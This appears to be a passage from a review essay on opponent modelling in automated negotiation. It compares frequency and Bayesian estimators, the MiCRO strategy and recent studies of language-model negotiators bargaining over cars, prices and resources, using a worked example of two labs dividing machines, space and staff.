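| Opponent model | Average utility | Average distance of deals from the Pareto frontier | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.0007 | 7,220 |
| HardHeaded's frequency model | 0.7260 | 0.0017 | 7,218 |
| Smith's frequency model | 0.7156 | 0.0068 | 4,745 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.0059 | 7,352 |
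| Hindriks and Tykhonov's scalable Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 0.0071 | 4,836 |

HardHeaded's model raised the score by 0.0135, or 84% of the 0.016 that perfect knowledge added. The scalable Bayesian model did worse than no model, partly because its calculations left less time for making offers. When Baarslag and colleagues limited the number of rounds instead of the time, the Bayesian model scored 0.7124, compared with 0.7050 for no model. Smith's model, which was also slow, scored highest of the learned models under the round limit, with 0.7199.

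Even perfect knowledge added little, partly because the negotiators set their demands by the clock. A model could only help them make offers more attractive to the other side, so that a deal came slightly earlier, before their demands had fallen further. North, by contrast, uses the estimate to decide how much to demand in the final offer, and can lose the whole 0.9 if it is wrong.

The average benefit of perfect knowledge also conceals large differences between counterparts. Perfect knowledge added 0.068 against an agent called Gahboninho and 0.040 against IAMcrazyHaggler, but less than 0.01 against each of the other six. Both are competitive, so fewer deals are acceptable to both sides at any moment, and a negotiator without a model is more likely to miss them. HardHeaded is competitive too, but perfect knowledge added only 0.0015 against it. Baarslag and colleagues think this is because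 HardHeaded has a good model of its own and already proposes efficient deals.

The gain from perfect knowledge also depended on the scenario. It was 0.041 in the largest, which had 188,160 possible deals, but averaged only 0.001 in the three smallest, one of which had 27 deals, like the labs' negotiation. The gain was also larger when most possible deals were far from the frontier, because a negotiator choosing without a model would then waste more.

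Frequency models performed better when a counterpart violated the models' assumptions. For example, the agent IAMcrazyHaggler makes random offers above a high minimum. A frequency model correctly estimates that the agent values all of these offers about equally. A Bayesian model assumes that the offers follow a particular path of concessions, so the random changes distort its estimate, which gets worse as more offers arrive.

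### Which errors an accuracy score should count

Baarslag and colleagues compared the deals that agents reached in these tests, not the accuracy of the agents' estimates. A more accurate estimate does not always lead to a better deal, because only some errors change which offer an agent chooses.

An agent looking for efficient trades may need an accurate estimate of the Pareto frontier more than accurate issue weights. Suppose North decides to settle for 0.6. It can get this by keeping the machines and giving South the rest, or by keeping the space and half of the machines. The first deal is worth 0.9 to South and the second 0.65, so only the first is on the frontier. The next table shows which deal North would choose under three wrong beliefs, and repeats what North would earn from a final offer based on each belief.

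| What North believes | Total error in the three weights | What South gets if North settles for 0.6 | True value to South | North's utility from a final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4 | Staff and half the machines | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.0 | Staff and half the machines | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.0 | Space and staff | 0.9 | 0 |

The belief with the smallest error in the weights leads North to the wasteful deal, because it reverses the order of machines and space, and North has to choose which of the two to give up. The belief in the bottom row is badly wrong about staff but has machines and space in the right order, so it leads to the efficient deal. Baarslag and colleagues' negotiators faced this kind of choice on every turn. They needed to know which of several deals that were equally good for themselves was best for the other side, but not how much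 the other side valued each issue.

For a final offer, the beliefs rank in almost the opposite order. North then needs to know whether a particular deal is worth more than 0.5 to South, and gets this wrong under the bottom belief. Across all 27 deals, the correlation between estimated and true utilities is 0.59 under both of the lower two beliefs, even though one earns North 0.6 and the other earns nothing.

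An accuracy score is therefore useful only for judging uses that depend on the errors it counts. An agent looking for trades should be tested on how it ranks deals of equal value to itself, while an agent deciding how much to demand should be tested on deals close to the other side's limit. A single average over all deals or all weights can't replace either test. A similar mismatch made the mean squared errors in Konishi and colleagues' six-party game an uncertain guide to agreement.

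### Winning without an opponent model

Some negotiators do well without estimating anyone's payoffs. Baarslag and colleagues began their 2012 study with this objection to opponent modeling, saying that the top three agents in both the 2010 and 2011 competitions did not model the opponent. The claim is doubtful for 2011, because HardHeaded won that year and its frequency model of the opponent did best in the study's timed tests.

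A stronger case came ten years later from de Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*. His strategy is called MiCRO, for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". It works as follows:

1. Before the negotiation, list all possible deals from best to worst for yourself.
2. Propose the best deal on the list.
3. Whenever the other side has made at least as many different offers as you have, propose the next deal on your list. Otherwise, repeat an earlier offer chosen at random.
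4. Accept any offer at least as good as the worst deal you are currently willing to propose.
5. Never propose or accept a deal below your reservation value.

The bargaining strategy MiCRO only needs to rank the possible deals by its own preferences. It ignores the size of the other side's concessions, because a change that looks small to one player may be a large sacrifice for the other.

If both labs used MiCRO and North went first, North would make these offers.

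| North's offer | What North asks for | Value to North | Value to South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Machines, space and half the staff | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Machines and space | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Machines, staff and half the space | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Machines, half the space and half the staff | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Machines and half the space | 0.75 | 0.75 |

South's offers mirror North's, with staff in place of machines. After five offers each, the next deal on South's list is also worth 0.75 to it, so South accepts North's sixth offer. The labs reach the Pareto frontier even though neither lab has learned anything about the other's weights.

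This works because the deal is sixth on both lists. De Jonge proves that if the number of deals at least as good as a Pareto-optimal deal is the same for both players, that deal's utilities are the lowest MiCRO will settle for against a consistent opponent. (An opponent is inconsistent if, for example, it rejects an offer and later proposes something worse for itself.) He calculated these minimum utilities for the 35 scenarios of the 2012 and 2013 competitions, setting reservation values to zero. In 29 of them, both players' minimums were within 0.1 of their utilities at the Nash point, and in 20 they were within 0.05.

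MiCRO did correspondingly well in tournaments, although many of the agents it faced had elaborate opponent models. Against the top three agents of 2018, it averaged 0.667, counting matches against itself, while the next best agent averaged 0.654. On the same measure, it also finished ahead of the best agents of 2012 and 2013 and tied with the 2019 winner, AgentGG. Without the matches against itself, it only shared first place in the 2012 group.

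In other scenarios, bargaining by counting offers could work out badly for North. Suppose South had a hundred deals that it valued between 0.9 and 1, while North's utility fell quickly as it moved down its own list. South could make a hundred new offers and give up only 0.1, and North would answer each one with a further concession. With even a rough estimate of South's payoffs, North could see that South was conceding almost nothing.

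MiCRO also doesn't take account of how strong or weak a player's fallback is until its offers reach that fallback. In the labs' case, it would settle at 0.75 each, although the Nash point gives South 0.9 because South has an alternative and North does not. North also could not use MiCRO to exploit the chance to make a final offer, which would earn North 0.9 if North knew South's weights and South accepted anything above its fallback.

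De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to automated negotiation, and he offers MiCRO as a benchmark, not as a strategy for practical use or for bargaining with people. He criticises the competition scenarios as too simple to show what a sophisticated agent can do. That criticism also applies to the 2012 tests of opponent models, which drew most of their scenarios from the same competitions. The two sets of results are compatible. In the 2012 tests, adding a good model to a fixed strategy helped slightly, while MiCRO used a different way of making concessions and did as well as strategies that had models.

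Later results are mixed. MiCRO entered the competition and came ninth of 19 in 2022, then second of 15 in 2023, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*. Shymanski's ChargingBoul came second in 2022, but it rarely used its estimate of preferences.

The 2025 study extended MiCRO to three parties. This version makes a new offer only if every other player has proposed or accepted at least as many different deals as it has, so it doesn't keep conceding while one player refuses to move. On a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 81.4 against three past winners, which averaged 80.5, 79.6 and 75.8. The gap between first and second place may be due to chance.

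Even in these scenarios, the third player's best strategy depended on what the other two used. If both used MiCRO, the third did best by using it too, averaging 83.7. But if one used MiCRO and the other used PonPoko, the 2017 winner, MiCRO was the worst of the third player's four choices. It scored 63.1, compared with 70.1 for the best choice.

### Evidence from 2026

Two recent studies partly test whether better estimates still lead to better deals. Li and colleagues split their language-model negotiations in half by how accurate the agents' models of their partners were when scored afterwards. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The difference was larger on the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, which the more accurate half chose in 26.7% of deals and the less accurate half in 18.8%.

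This pattern fits the earlier explanation that an error matters only if it changes a choice. Recognising a shared interest leads directly to a better deal, while knowing more about the remaining issues may not. But Li and colleagues measured accuracy after the negotiations had ended and did not vary it. Some conversations may have been clearer than others, which would have helped both the negotiators and the model that later read the transcripts.

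The other study, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), compares ways of representing an estimate. It simulates a freight market in which carriers and shippers bargain over prices, with nine kinds of agent on each side. Every carrier negotiates with all the shippers at once. A matching procedure then determines which of the agreed deals go ahead, and carriers without a match earn nothing.

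Three of the agents chose their offers by expected value but estimated differently what a shipper would pay:

- **OPT** took the shipper's last offer and added a fixed cushion of 7.5% of the route's reference price.
- **OPT2** fitted a straight line to all of the shipper's offers, extended it by one step and added the same cushion.
- **IS** drew 24 possible limits at random, between the shipper's last offer and a price higher by 22.5% of the reference price, and averaged its expected payoff over them.

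The table gives each agent's average margin as a carrier, in dollars per negotiation, and the share of negotiations in which it was matched.

| Agent | Equal numbers | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $80 (79%) | $79 (87%) | $75 (76%) |
| OPT2 | $84 (80%) | $114 (91%) | $64 (69%) |
| IS | $71 (69%) | $115 (82%) | $31 (23%) |

IS considered many possible limits but was not the best negotiator overall. Its range was wide and never narrowed in response to the pattern of earlier offers. IS was also more optimistic than OPT: the average limit it drew was above the shipper's last offer by 11.25% of the reference price, compared with 7.5% for OPT. That optimism probably helped when shippers had few carriers to choose from. When shippers were scarce, they could take a cheaper deal from a rival, and IS lost most of its matches. The agents differ in other ways, so their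 estimates may not explain the whole difference in results.

A fourth agent, R, followed fixed rules and did not estimate the other side's limit. As a carrier in the balanced market, it lost an average of $46 per negotiation. As a shipper, it earned $1,094, slightly more than OPT, OPT2 or IS, although differences that small could easily be due to chance. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues give no general ranking of agents with and without estimates because R did badly as a carrier and well as a shipper.

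## Why a correct estimate may not improve the deal

Baarslag and colleagues' test negotiators used a fixed rule to turn an estimate of the counterpart's payoffs into an offer, so a good estimate usually increased their own payoff slightly. A language model has no such rule, so it may work out what the counterpart wants and still make an offer that doesn't use that information.

### Knowing, predicting and using

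Suppose North knows South's weights and its reservation value of 0.5. North can calculate that a deal giving South only the staff is worth 0.6 to South. But North can't be sure that South will accept, because South may hold out for a better offer in the next round. Even if North correctly predicts that South would accept, it may add the office space because South seems to want it, which lowers North's own payoff from 0.9 to 0.6.

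Knowing what a counterpart wants, predicting what it will do, and choosing offers that profit from either are separate abilities, so an agent can be good at the first two and still bargain badly.

### A seller who knows what the buyer wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car. The two agents had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, car model and warranty. Each agent valued the terms according to its own random weights. The researchers gave neither agent, one agent or both a list that ranked the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. They ran 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3-235B. An agent's utility is 0 at its walk-away point and 1 for its ideal contract.

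| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Failed negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving only the seller a list raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. These averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failed negotiations count as 0, the buyer's average utility stays at about 0.56 and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

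The buyer's gain in completed deals is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss and the rise in failures are each less than twice theirs. The failure rate also varied between runs, and only 5% of negotiations failed when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the condition without lists. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016, while failures went from 11% to 10%. The reliable result is that informing the seller helped the buyer in completed deals and did not help the seller.

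In a second experiment, giving both sides lists did reduce waste, cutting the average distance from the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek. A correct estimate can therefore make a deal more efficient without benefiting the agent that holds it.

### Concessions without payment

Both models write out their reasoning before each message. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side's preferences. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, while sellers improved more slowly. In one case, before anyone had made an offer, the buyer correctly wrote that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual service.

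The prompt repeated the list at every turn, so this accuracy shows that the agents paid attention to the list, not that they could have inferred its contents. Agents without a list were less accurate but still did better than chance.

To find out how agents used their beliefs, the researchers calculated two numbers each time an agent revised its offer:

c = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f)

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θₖ) · Δₖ

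The first measures concessions. Δ_f is the change in the offer on feature f, and d_f is 1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent thinks the counterpart prefers. The second measures the agent's own gain on the K features with the largest weights θₖ in its utility function.

Suppose North has proposed splitting everything equally and believes that South cares most about staff. If North offers South the rest of the staff and asks for nothing in return, c is 0.5 and North gains 0 on machines, its own top priority. Its utility falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If North also asks for the rest of the machines, c is still 0.5, but North gains 0.5 on machines and its utility rises to 0.75.

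Qwen's agents seldom made the second kind of move. On turns when they conceded something, their average gain on their own priorities was close to zero or negative. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions. Sellers also gave up features without getting a higher price. When the two sides wanted different options for a feature such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Average final prices differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

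The price comparison is better evidence of poor trading than the negative values of g. A seller that opens with a high price eventually has to lower it, and every reduction makes g smaller, even when the deal requires it.

The opening price seemed to matter more than either side's preferences. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed, but was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents adjusted from the opening number instead of looking for good trades, but the researchers did not vary the opening price themselves, so something else could have affected both prices.

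In the second experiment, the researchers made some agents fill in a template before every offer, naming a feature to give up and one to demand in exchange. When both sides had lists, the distance from the frontier was almost the same with the template (0.058) as without it (0.053), while failures rose from 13% to 20%. This suggests that agents had not simply forgotten to ask for something in return. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller then offered to include accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000, which was also a reasonable trade but undid the buyer's proposal.

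### Information and opening demands in newer models

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found a larger loss from being informed in five other models. Two copies of a model bargained over the price of an everyday item such as rice or soap. They named prices at the same time in each of up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. An agent knew either the other side's exact reservation price or only the range it came from. The table gives the agent's average share of the possible gain over 80 negotiations per condition.

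| Model | Seller's share, neither informed | Seller's share, only seller informed | Buyer's share, neither informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Every model did worse in both roles when it knew the other side's limit. Agents without this information opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5–7% when both sides were informed. Not knowing the limit led these agents to open with tougher demands than informed agents did. They also conceded less and finished with better deals.

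Models can sometimes use such information. Claude Opus 4.7 profited from knowing the counterpart's type in TERMS-Bench, where the counterpart followed fixed rules. In the results above, the counterpart was another copy of the model, and its tough opening could influence the informed side.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in a price game. In the shortest version, one side made a single offer and the other accepted or refused it. The study compared telling only the seller both sides' limits with telling both sides only whether a profitable deal was possible. When the seller made the offer, knowing both limits raised its average gain for all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, that knowledge left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

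Erdogan and colleagues studied another game, in which two agents traded resources over up to eight messages. They compared agents that knew only how the other side ranked the resources with agents that knew its exact values. Some of the newest models used the exact values to take more for themselves. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to exploit the first, exact values led GPT-6 Sol to make more counteroffers that helped the proposer but reduced the total gain, with the average rising from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's share of the maximum total gain rose by 11 percentage points, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. With Claude Sonnet 5, exact values helped both agents. Both agents had the exact values in these comparisons, so the results don't show what one agent would gain from being the only one informed.

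### Predicting the next move

Knowing a counterpart's preferences may be less useful than knowing how it will respond. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* asked the small model Qwen3-4B to write down, at each decision, what the counterpart wanted, the model's own move and how the counterpart would respond. Before training with the paper's method, SocialRL, the model identified preferences correctly 62% of the time and predicted the next action 54% of the time. Asking for these steps lowered its average utility from 0.454 to 0.353.

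Training on examples written by GPT-5.2 raised utility to 0.546 when the examples included all three steps and to 0.500 when they included only actions. Across the trained versions, utility rose with accuracy about actions but hardly with accuracy about preferences.

The comparison favours prediction partly because training changed prediction accuracy more. Accuracy in predicting actions rose by about 30 percentage points, while accuracy about preferences rose only to between 63% and 71%. Preference accuracy varied too little to show a strong relationship with utility, even if preferences matter. Good negotiation might also make the counterpart easier to predict, since it will usually accept a clearly attractive offer.

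### When a wrong estimate is good enough

In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested three models on 44 difficult cases from Deal or No Deal and found that the model with the least accurate estimates reached the best deals. Both agents followed a set procedure. Each listed the valuations the other might have, removed those that didn't fit the other's refusals, and looked for the division that gave it the most without making either side prefer the other's share.

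| Model | True valuation still on the list at the end | Joint score, out of a possible 12.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 12.11 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 12.31 |

The differences in score are small, but dropping the true valuation from its list more often clearly did not lower Claude 3 Opus's score. Hua and colleagues explain that different valuations can imply the same best division, meaning the one with the highest joint score among divisions where neither player would rather have the other's share. In every case, at least one valuation still on the list led to a division that was also best under the true valuation.

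Two of North's five wrong hypotheses pass the same test. If South's weights were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the best division would give North the machines and South the rest. If they were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the best division would give North both the machines and the space. Under South's true weights, both divisions have the highest possible total, 1.5. But North gets 0.6 from the first and 0.9 from the second, so an error that doesn't affect the total can still affect North's share.

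A procedure for finding fair divisions can let the other side take more. When two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet bargained and only the first player used the procedure, that player scored 4.88 and the other scored 6.57.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that language models plan poorly across several turns. This fits the case where the buyer won a trade-in and the seller immediately took it back. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, language models captured 95% of the possible gain before subtracting losses from delay, but only 66% afterward. They averaged 2.98 rounds to finish, while a Bayesian benchmark averaged 1.25 and kept 96% of the gain.

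But in simpler games, models also fail to use information they encode. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical models to decode hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy, from a language model's internal activity. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on two-action games, a form of poker and a hidden-identity game. Acting optimally on the decoded information would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. In some of these games, the opponent followed a fixed strategy that ignored earlier moves, so the language model did not need to plan ahead. The decoded information may not be in a form the language model can use, but putting it into the prompt did not consistently help.

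A second explanation is that developers train language models to be helpful and agreeable. Before SocialRL training, Qwen3-4B opened as a buyer at 96% of the most it was willing to pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or a budget. After training that rewarded only the final outcome, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed its limit. Its utility in that game rose from 0.17 to 0.84. This shows how much agreeableness can hurt a buyer, but a buyer can bid low and keep its limit private without knowing anything about the seller.

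Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training can help a model use information. They trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer that knew the seller's limit and rewarded it only for its own gain. Training lowered the price by about 0.45 of the possible gain when the buyer knew the seller's limit, but by only 0.13–0.19 when the seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer did not know the seller's. This difference suggests that the buyer learned to use the information, although it may just have performed best under the conditions it trained in.

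The instructions in the car negotiations may also have encouraged agreement. Agents read that "Making a deal is important!" and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. Informed agents also received advice on how to exploit the other side's priorities, so their prompts encouraged them both to agree and to seek an advantage.

The third explanation is that the estimate barely matters in some tasks. Cosentino and colleagues set each agent's walk-away point at its worst permitted contract, so almost any permitted contract was better than no deal. A seller with one final offer would hardly have needed to know the buyer's priorities. Erdogan and colleagues found that the value of exact information depended on how many resources there were to trade. With two resources, GPT-5.1's total gain was 97% of the maximum with rankings alone and 88% with exact information. With ten resources,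 exact information raised the total from 64% to 80%.

This could explain why information sometimes has no effect, but not why all five models did worse with it when bargaining over everyday items. I think excessive accommodation explains those losses more convincingly, because the agents only had to hold out for a better price but asked for less instead.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

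The labs' final offer would make a suitable test because a better estimate can raise North's payoff. If all six hypotheses about South are equally likely, North's best offer without further information earns 0.5, but North can earn 0.725 on average if it learns South's weights first.

A researcher could have a language model play North against a program that plays South by fixed rules. In half of the games, the model would receive South's true weights. Some games would allow one final offer and others ten rounds. A search program would also play North with the same information, to show how much knowing the weights helps in each version. The researcher would then repeat the test with a copy of the model trained to maximise its own payoff, using only single-offer games so that it would not learn to plan across rounds.

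| Main cause | Benefit of the true weights with one offer | Benefit with ten rounds | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning | Large | Small | The search program benefits in both versions |
| Excessive accommodation | Small | Small | The trained copy benefits more than the original |
| Estimate barely matters | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | The search program benefits little wherever the model does |

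The benefit of having the true weights is North's payoff with them minus its payoff without them. The payoff alone would be misleading, because training could teach the model to demand more whether or not it used the weights. If the trained copy benefited from the weights when there was one offer but not when there were ten rounds, accommodation and poor planning would both help explain why a correct estimate had not improved the deal.
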